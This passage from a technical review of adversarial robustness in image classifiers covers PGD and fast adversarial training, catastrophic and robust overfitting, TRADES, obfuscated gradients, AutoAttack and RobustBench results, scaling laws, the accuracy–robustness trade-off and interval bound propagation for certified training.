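Mądry and colleagues found the similar final losses mentioned earlier by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each of a handful of test images. The losses for a given image had no outliers, but the peaks were about as far apart as random points in the ball, so the runs had not all reached the same one. There seem to be many different ways to fool a network on a given image, and nearly all of those that PGD finds raise the loss by about the same amount. Training against PGD also steadily reduced the loss under attack,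 which suggests that the updates did not undo one another.

The 100,000 runs would probably have found an isolated, much higher peak if PGD reached it from more than about 3 in 100,000 starting points, but they could have missed a rarer one. A region half as wide as the ball in only 17 pixel values, and as wide as the ball in all the others, contains fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the starting points, and even an MNIST image has 784 pixels. The evidence is also limited to attacks that follow gradients. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack of this kind would do much better than PGD, but their conjecture does not cover other kinds of search.

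### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%. It scored 95.6% under the one-step attack, while an ordinary network with 99.2% clean accuracy scored 6.4%. Stronger attacks reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy further, to 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points, the strongest attack tested. The extra steps and starting points therefore reduced accuracy by about four points, even though the losses were tightly clustered.

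For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained three copies of a wide network in different ways and tested each at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

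Digits are easier to protect than natural photographs because their pixels are nearly all black or white. A change of 0.3 turns a 0 into at most 0.3 and a 1 into at least 0.7, so a threshold at 0.5 removes the disturbance. Photographs have no such gap between light and dark pixels. The adversarially trained digit network learned a version of this thresholding. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three rescaled and thresholded the image. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

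Robust training also needs a larger network. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny digit classifier and repeatedly doubled its size. Small versions learned the task well from clean images, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. This is a sensible solution when a network can do no better, because a model that gives each of ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise it. A small network that distinguishes between the digits may have a much higher loss under attack. Larger networks did not collapse to a single answer, and their loss under attack kept falling as they grew.

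### Catastrophic overfitting

The middle row of the CIFAR-10 table shows a failure of the inner search. The network trained on one-step attacks had 95.1% accuracy against them, higher than on clean images, but 0.0% against PGD. The one-step disturbance depends on the correct label, so a network can learn to infer the label from the disturbance.

One-step adversarial training looked hopeless until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, started the attack from a random point near the image. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, one-step training from the original image gave 0.00% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. A random start with a step of 10/255 raised this to 46.06%, for a small fraction of the usual computation. Seven-step training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%. With a step of 16/255, however, the one-step method's accuracy fell back to 0.00%. They named this failure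 "catastrophic overfitting" because a fairly robust model suddenly lost its robustness.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked the collapse during training. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who monitored only the one-step attack would have thought the model had suddenly become more robust.

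They also measured the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear, and a cosine near 0 means they are almost unrelated. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass. The one-step attack had been nearly as strong as PGD before the collapse, but afterwards the gradient at the original image gave almost no information about the rest of the ball. The effect also occurred in a one-layer network with four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

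Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training disturbances more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing ten-step PGD to move every pixel by the full 8/255, which removes most of the variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD. They concluded that a random start helps mainly by making the final disturbance shorter on average, which keeps the attack where the loss is closer to linear. A one-step attack with no randomness and its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as one with a random start (45.35% and 45.60%, both with early stopping). Random starts also only delay the problem. At a radius of 10/255, one-step training with random starts failed completely, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that at the usual radius they postponed the collapse from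 about the 20th pass to the 70th.

Researchers have since proposed many fixes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty, GradAlign, for misalignment between the two gradients. It prevented the collapse at radii up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 passes, but training took about three times as long as with the plain one-step method, losing much of the time saved. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) lets the collapse happen and then runs a few batches of PGD training. The network recovers each time, even without random starts. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* starts each attack from disturbances found earlier in training. *SORA* (2026) proposes a second-order attack for fast training. It also reports that other methods adapt the step size, including one from 2025 that sets it separately for each image.

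The collapse still has no agreed explanation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. On this view the one-step disturbance is the trigger, which fits the odd result that the CIFAR-10 network did better on attacked images than on clean ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights. The linearity account describes the moment of collapse well but may be incomplete. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that at a radius of 6/255 the random-start version collapsed early while the plain one-step version did not, the reverse of their results on smaller data sets.

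### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked images, so the developer cannot directly control how much clean accuracy is lost. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) first splits the error under the worst disturbance into two parts. One is the error on clean images. The other, the boundary error, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but would misclassify under some allowed disturbance. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network above, the clean error is 12.7% and the error under attack is 54.2%, so the boundary error is at least 41.5%.

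Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part. Let f(x) be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\,L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x_i),f(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second compares the model's predictions on the clean and altered images, and the inner search looks for the disturbance that makes them differ most. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. The search has to begin with a little random noise, because at the clean image the two predictions agree and the gradient is zero. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so a developer can also compute it for unlabelled images.

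On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight from 1 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%. The network from Mądry and colleagues scored 47.04% under the same attack. With a smaller network, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised accuracy under attack from 26.53% to 50.64%.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the trade-off is unavoidable. Points lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between stretches of length ε. The perfect classifier makes no errors on clean points, but an adversary who can move a point by ε can make it wrong everywhere. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without the adversary. The example is valid, but it doesn't show that robust image classifiers must lose clean accuracy, because a small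 move in it can change the correct label. For images, S is usually chosen on the assumption that this never happens.

### Robust overfitting

Even when the inner search keeps working, a model can become less robust on new images as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this with PGD training, whereas longer training seldom does much harm in ordinary deep learning. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the size of the training steps. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling. When they trained a publicly released ImageNet model further, its error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

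What Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, the training attack stops finding harmful disturbances, so a stronger attack reveals the problem even on the training images. In robust overfitting, the attack still works, but the model's resistance to it carries over less and less to images outside the training set. Repairing the search for disturbances is therefore not enough, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw robustness on test images decline slightly in longer runs even with GradAlign.

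The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them regularly during training, and kept the version of the model that did best on them. On a smaller network this gave an error of 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% of the best version at any point in training. Penalties on the weights and two popular ways of altering the training images all did worse when training ran to the end, with errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Adding a large set of extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, clearly reduced the error further, to 40.2%, but only when combined with early stopping. Larger networks were also more robust, though they still got worse if training went on too long.

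Early stopping also explains much of TRADES's apparent advantage over plain PGD training. With the same architecture and attack, plain PGD training had an error of 42.3% when stopped at its best point, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES. The TRADES result had also come from a model saved before training ended, and when Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Its adjustable weight is still useful to developers who want to choose a balance between accuracy on clean and attacked images.

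Some researchers think the objective is at fault. In the usual formulation, the attacker maximises the same loss that the model minimises, which makes training a zero-sum game. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) list robust overfitting among the faults of methods built on this formulation and propose giving the attacker and the model different objectives.

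### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods keep the min-max structure. Some vary the strength of the attack by image or class, some soften the hard labels to limit robust overfitting, and others add a small module inside the network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) places one such module, A3, near the end of the network. A3 computes a factor s between 0 and 1 for each channel of a layer's output and damps the channel by multiplying it by 1 − s. During training it also produces an amplified copy, multiplied by 1 + s, as an example of what to avoid. One extra loss term penalises the model if the damped version does worse on an attacked image than the amplified version does on the clean one. Another pulls the damped outputs for clean and attacked images together, and away from the amplified output.

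Gonçalves and colleagues added the A3 module to PGD training of a common 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, at the usual radius of 8/255. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 49.12% to 58.66%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Under AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, accuracy rose from 44.28% to 47.28%. The gain under PGD was about three times as large as under AutoAttack, which suggests that the module works partly by making PGD worse at finding adversarial examples, even though its designers kept every operation differentiable to avoid that problem. In the same comparison, a 2021 module called CAS raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 0.9 points and lowered it under AutoAttack by the same amount.

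## What the CIFAR-10 benchmark shows about robustness gains and their cost

Since 2017, a standard test of robust image classifiers has been to measure their accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Because the task has stayed the same, its history shows how much of the apparent progress came from better training and how much from testing against weak attacks.

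### Defences that hid their gradients

PGD relies on the gradient of the loss, so a defence can make it fail by making the gradient useless, without making harmful disturbances any rarer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference, whose designers all claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their designers' claims held up. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

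Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.68 becomes 1111110000, and the seventh digit changes to 1 only when the value passes 0.7. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though increasing this pixel by 0.03 would change its code. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of the encoding. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

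The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, using their own attack for the inner search, and reported 80% accuracy. The stronger attack cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. As in one-step training, the network had learned to resist only the disturbances that its weak inner search found.

Some symptoms of obfuscated gradients are easy to check for. A single-step attack should not beat one with many steps, and an attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image. If any of these conditions fails, the attack is probably flawed and the accuracy figure too high.

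### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, and researchers often tested their own defences badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a standard test, AutoAttack, with no settings to tune. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

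1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss;
2. the same search with a different loss;
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction;
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's outputs but no gradients.

The second attack is needed because the usual loss can hide the gradient by itself. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. These scores correspond to a probability of about 87% for the correct class. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction, but it pushes that probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's loss does not depend on the scale:

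$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the correct class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and the multiplication doesn't change it. (AutoAttack uses a variant that targets particular wrong classes.) One 2020 model scored 89.48% under the first attack and 0.00% under the second.

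Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the original paper had used an attack that needed much more computation, and the two results differed by only 0.03 points. Networks trained with well-established methods lost little accuracy, with Mądry and colleagues' network falling from 47.04% to 44.04% and the TRADES network from 56.43% to 53.08%. Several defences that had appeared stronger lost far more, including one that fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

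Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*. They exclude three kinds of model on which standard attacks tend to fail: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and they publish any lower accuracy that results.

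### How a fixed test can be overfitted

An AutoAttack score is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A model can therefore rank higher on a leaderboard sorted by this score by being more robust or by being harder to attack with AutoAttack's four methods. Once the test is public, a researcher can keep adjusting a defence until its score rises, without knowing which of the two caused the rise.

Croce and colleagues anticipated this problem and had already seen AutoAttack overestimate a model's robustness. The model's designers had reported 52.4% accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Square Attack took accuracy more than 10 points lower than the gradient-based attacks had, which suggested the gradients were misleading. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than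 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

Even an ordinary-looking network can withstand an attack without being robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with a fully differentiable denoising stage in front. They kept about 80–90% accuracy under a standard PGD attack, although other attacks could break them completely. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review and testing toolkit, cites a newer attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It also cites a 2025 finding that TRADES can hide gradients at some settings, which matters because recent record models use the TRADES loss.

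### Scores from 2017 to 2026

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) report scores that are among the highest since 2023. The table lists them with some of the leading earlier models, all at a radius of 8/255.

| Year | Main ingredients | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
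|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra training images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 2021 | Extra images and better data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| 2023 | Images from a better generative model | 93.26% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | About 500 million images and more computation | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, added to the previous model | 93.63% | 75.28% |

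Almost all of the 31-point gain came from models that still used adversarial training, with more data, larger networks and refinements to the procedure. The last step, MeanSparse, does not change the trained weights. For each channel in the network, it computes the mean and standard deviation over the training set, then replaces values close to the mean with the mean. If the mean is 2 and the cut-off is 0.25, every value from 1.75 to 2.25 becomes 2, so a disturbance that moves the value from 2.0 to 2.2 has no effect.

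The operation also has zero gradient within that band, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients. They report that robustness also improves under gradient-free attacks, and that an attack designed around MeanSparse lowers accuracy only slightly. Some of the improvement therefore seems real, but the 75.28% figure is less reliable than the underlying model's 73.71%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review from July 2026, still lists the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10 and notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Researchers have continued to propose additions to the top models. One, from *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), is a classifier that compares an image's internal features with a typical example of each class. Wang reports better robustness after brief further training. Because the classifier obscures gradients,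 Wang designed a test that uses attacks from several substitute models. The leaderboard uses a different test, so its scores are not directly comparable with Wang's.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the quality of the images by using seven versions of the image generators. One of their formulas for the loss is

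$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Better images change B and reduce E. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but E remains however large both become.

The fitted laws imply that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their computing budgets. With the same training computation as the 2023 record, a network less than a third of the size scored 71.59%, about a point higher. The laws also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance, which Bartoldson and colleagues also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best model took a little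 over 10²¹ operations.

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every training step includes an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this compute in forward passes, or single evaluations of the network. An ordinary training step takes about three, one to compute the loss and the equivalent of two to compute its gradient. In their version of TRADES, each training step uses 20 forward passes for ten attack steps, one for the clean predictions that guide the attack, and six for the final update. The total is 27, nine times as many as in an ordinary step.

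The 10³⁰ figure is an extrapolation from experiments that used a little over 10²² operations in total, and it assumes today's algorithms and one family of networks. It is a good argument against relying on scale alone, but it is much weaker as a forecast because a modest error in a fitted exponent would change it enormously.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, that the training method is limited, or that some attacked images are impossible to classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

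About three points of the remaining 9.5% are not due to the attack, because the human raters also misread more than a tenth of the 2,629 images in their clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues also counted invalid images directly and got a lower figure, 727 images or 7.3% of the test set. They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Some of the invalid images had become unrecognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model, as if the attack had changed what the picture showed.

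Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. There were only three raters, all from the same team, and they looked only at images that had fooled one model. A different attack might have made other images invalid too. Still, the result contradicts the assumption, which Croce and colleagues also make, that no allowed change alters the correct label.

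For those images the uncertainty set is too large, so the robust objective rewards the wrong behaviour. If a disturbance makes a horse look like a ship, adversarial training penalises the model for answering "ship". Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create invalid images. Because the right limit differs from image to image, a smaller radius would reduce the problem but also exclude harmless disturbances that the model ought to withstand.

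The same set is also too small because it leaves out changes such as rotation. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst of these attacks, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report the new model's clean and attacked accuracy but seldom give the same network's accuracy after ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for the 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards, though only 90 of them had a published score for an ordinarily trained model with exactly the same architecture. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy for those 90 compared with their ordinary counterparts, and for all 186 compared with the best ordinary model of any kind.

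| Data set and allowed change | Exact matches | Loss against same architecture | Loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 41 | 7.92 points | 12.01 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 9 | 4.04 points | 7.71 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 10 | 13.96 points | 29.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.52 points | 17.88 points |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. With the same limit on how much each pixel can change, robust models lose about 1.8 times as much accuracy on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 when compared with ordinary models of the same architecture, and about 2.5 times as much when compared with the best ordinary model. Results on CIFAR-10 may therefore understate how much accuracy robust models lose on harder tasks.

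The choice of baseline can double the apparent loss of accuracy from adversarial training. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, at 99.50% accuracy, uses a different architecture from most robust models, so comparing against it also attributes the effect of that difference to adversarial training. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but it can understate the loss. Some robust networks were trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, while the ordinary networks they are compared with may have been trained only on the standard data. An ordinary network trained on the same extra images might be more accurate, which would make the true loss larger.

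When no baseline with the same architecture existed, Bunzel used one with a similar architecture, and at least one of these substitute baselines looks wrong. The top CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the same figure given for that substitute on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The comparisons using the same architecture are therefore safer evidence, and they agree with the original CIFAR-10 experiment, in which Mądry and colleagues' network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy compared with an ordinarily trained copy.

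### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Robust models' accuracy on both clean and attacked images has risen since 2017, so a more robust model need not be less accurate than its predecessors. It is harder to determine whether the best possible robust model must be less accurate than the best possible ordinary one.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data, a robust classifier must be less accurate on unperturbed inputs. In their example, one strong feature matches the label, say, 95% of the time, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 900 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has the same means but a standard deviation of only 1/30, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An adversary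 who can move every feature by 0.2 can turn a mean of 0.1 into −0.1, which cuts this rule's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1, keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

The conflict affects every classifier for these data, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean error of at most e has an accuracy of at most pe/(1 − p) under this attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 1% clean error is at most 19% accurate under attack.

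The proof is sound, but its example may not resemble photographs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that even the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes differed by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the usual radius of 8/255. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on these images. Suppose it gives each point the class of the nearest image. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, moving an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so its label stays the same.

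That classifier needs the correct labels of the test images in advance, so the argument shows that a robust classifier exists but not that one can be learned from training data. The argument also covers only the images in the data set. A few tens of thousands of photographs can be far apart even if the classes meet somewhere between them, and the invalid images suggest that some classes do meet. Yang and colleagues' result is good evidence that much of today's accuracy loss comes from imperfect training, but it does not show that the loss could be zero at this radius.

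Lack of data is another possible cause. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in d dimensions. At a suitable noise level, one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number needed for robust learning grows roughly as √d, whatever the algorithm, so quadrupling the dimensions roughly doubles the data required. But a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists in this model and can be learned with enough data, so the result does not support the view that robustness must reduce clean accuracy.

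The CIFAR-10 record fits this explanation fairly well. Most of the large gains came with the use of extra or synthetic training images. Amini and colleagues report that one leading network from 2023 scored 93.44% on attacked training images but only 73.87% on attacked test images, so most of its errors on attacked test images were failures to generalise. More data should narrow that gap, although the plateau predicted by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that it will not close completely while the test includes invalid images.

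### Ignoring the rarest disturbances

Some of the trade-off comes from insisting on the very worst disturbance, however rare it is. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues proposed a softer objective. The developer draws disturbances δ at random from S and chooses a small share ρ to ignore. The loss on an example is then the lowest level that the remaining disturbances do not exceed:

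$$q_\rho(\theta,x,y)=\min\big\{u:\ \Pr_{\delta}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\le u\big]\ge 1-\rho\big\}$$

Training aims to minimise the mean of this quantity over the data. Setting ρ to 0 gives essentially the usual worst case, and 0.5 gives the median. Because the quantity is hard to optimise directly, Robey and colleagues instead minimise the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of disturbances, which is never smaller than the quantity it replaces.

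Even a tiny ρ can make a large difference. In the example with 900 weak features, an adversary can shift their average by 0.2. If each feature instead moves by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, the average typically shifts by about 0.004, and only about one random disturbance in a hundred lowers it by more than 0.009. With ρ = 1%, a classifier can therefore rely on the weak features and keep almost all of its 99.9% clean accuracy. An attacker who searches for the rare harmful disturbance would still reduce its accuracy to 0.1%, so the softer objective suits random disturbances such as sensor noise much better than deliberate attacks.

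## Training against a provable bound on the worst case

PGD training lowers the loss that an attack finds, which may be below the true worst case. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss and adjusts the model to lower that bound. If the bound for an image is low enough, it guarantees that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of an error that an attack missed. They let every pixel of a handwritten 8 change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran 200 steps of PGD from ten starting points. The classifier still classified the image as an 8. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that caused it to classify the image as a 2.

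### Interval bound propagation

Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the network with a range. It starts from the range of each input and works out the range of each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. If the inputs have ranges with centres μ and half-widths r, the outputs have ranges with

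$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. IBP simply applies it to both ends of each range.

For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each of which can change by up to 0.1. It computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and its score is h₁ − h₂ + 0.3. The classification is correct if the score is positive.

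| Quantity | Undisturbed value | Range from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Score | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

IBP gets −0.1 by combining the lowest h₁ (0.8) with the highest h₂ (1.2), but these cannot occur together because the first requires x₁ = 0.9 and the second requires x₁ = 1.1. Both sums stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and the score is 0.3 − 2x₂, which never falls below 0.1. The prediction is therefore safe, although IBP cannot certify it.

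A classifier with many classes has a score for each. Gowal and colleagues build a pessimistic list of scores, ẑ, from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. Training minimises a mixture of the loss on the ordinary scores z and the loss on the pessimistic ones:

$$\kappa\,L(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,L(\hat z,y)$$

They start with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, which is ordinary training, then slowly lower κ to 1/2 and raise the radius to its target. They found the gradual increase in the radius necessary. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as evaluating the network twice. On a small digit classifier, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD. An earlier certified method took two minutes.

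### How training tightens the bound

Interval bounds are usually too loose to certify much on an ordinary network, but training can change the network to make them tight. In the example, a network with the score 2.3 − 2 ReLU(x₂ + 1) gives the same score as the original at every allowed input. Its ReLU ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, so IBP gives the exact range of the score, 0.1 to 0.5. IBP can therefore certify this network but not the original, even though both are equally robust at this input.

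Gowal and colleagues measured this effect by comparing IBP with a much slower exact solver on their trained CIFAR-10 networks. At a radius of 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.56% of test images and the solver certified 32.04%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) work out which networks without ReLUs have exact interval bounds. In these networks, the true half-width of the output comes from multiplying the weight tables together and then taking absolute values. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so effects that should cancel add up instead. In the example, x₁ raises the score through h₁ and lowers it through h₂ by the same amount. The true half-width is 0.2, but IBP gives 0.4.

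In a two-layer network, the bounds are exact for every input box only if all the routes from a given input to a given output change that output in the same direction. Under this condition, if a network has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, its overall effect is a table of 100 numbers, and a developer can freely choose the signs of only 19 of them. Mao and colleagues conclude that IBP training makes networks easier to certify by tightening the bounds, but that this reduces clean accuracy. They also show that, before training, the bounds loosen exponentially with depth. In their experiments, making networks wider improved certified accuracy, but making them deeper did not.

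The loss of accuracy can be very large. Gowal and colleagues trained the same network in three ways on a version of ImageNet with small images. Clean accuracy was 51.2% with ordinary training, 48.5% with PGD training and 16.0% with IBP. IBP certified 6.1% of images at a radius of 1/255, which is not trivial, since a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 0.1% on the 1,000 classes. Still, few developers would accept a model with such low accuracy.

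### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

An obvious remedy is a bound that accounts for cancellation. Linear relaxations provide one by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the previous layer, then substituting back until only the inputs remain. In the example, this recovers 0.3 − 2x₂ and the exact minimum of 0.1.

The method has to approximate when a ReLU's input a can be either negative or positive. If a lies between l < 0 and u > 0, a relaxation that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used for training in 2018 encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

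$$\lambda a\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(a)\ \le\ \lambda(a-l),\qquad \lambda=\frac{u}{u-l}$$

With l = −1 and u = 3, λ is 0.75, so at a = 0 the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.75, although the true output is 0. A later relaxation, CROWN, keeps the same upper line, but its lower line is 0 if the range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and a otherwise. CROWN-IBP saves time by using intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's lines only for the final output.
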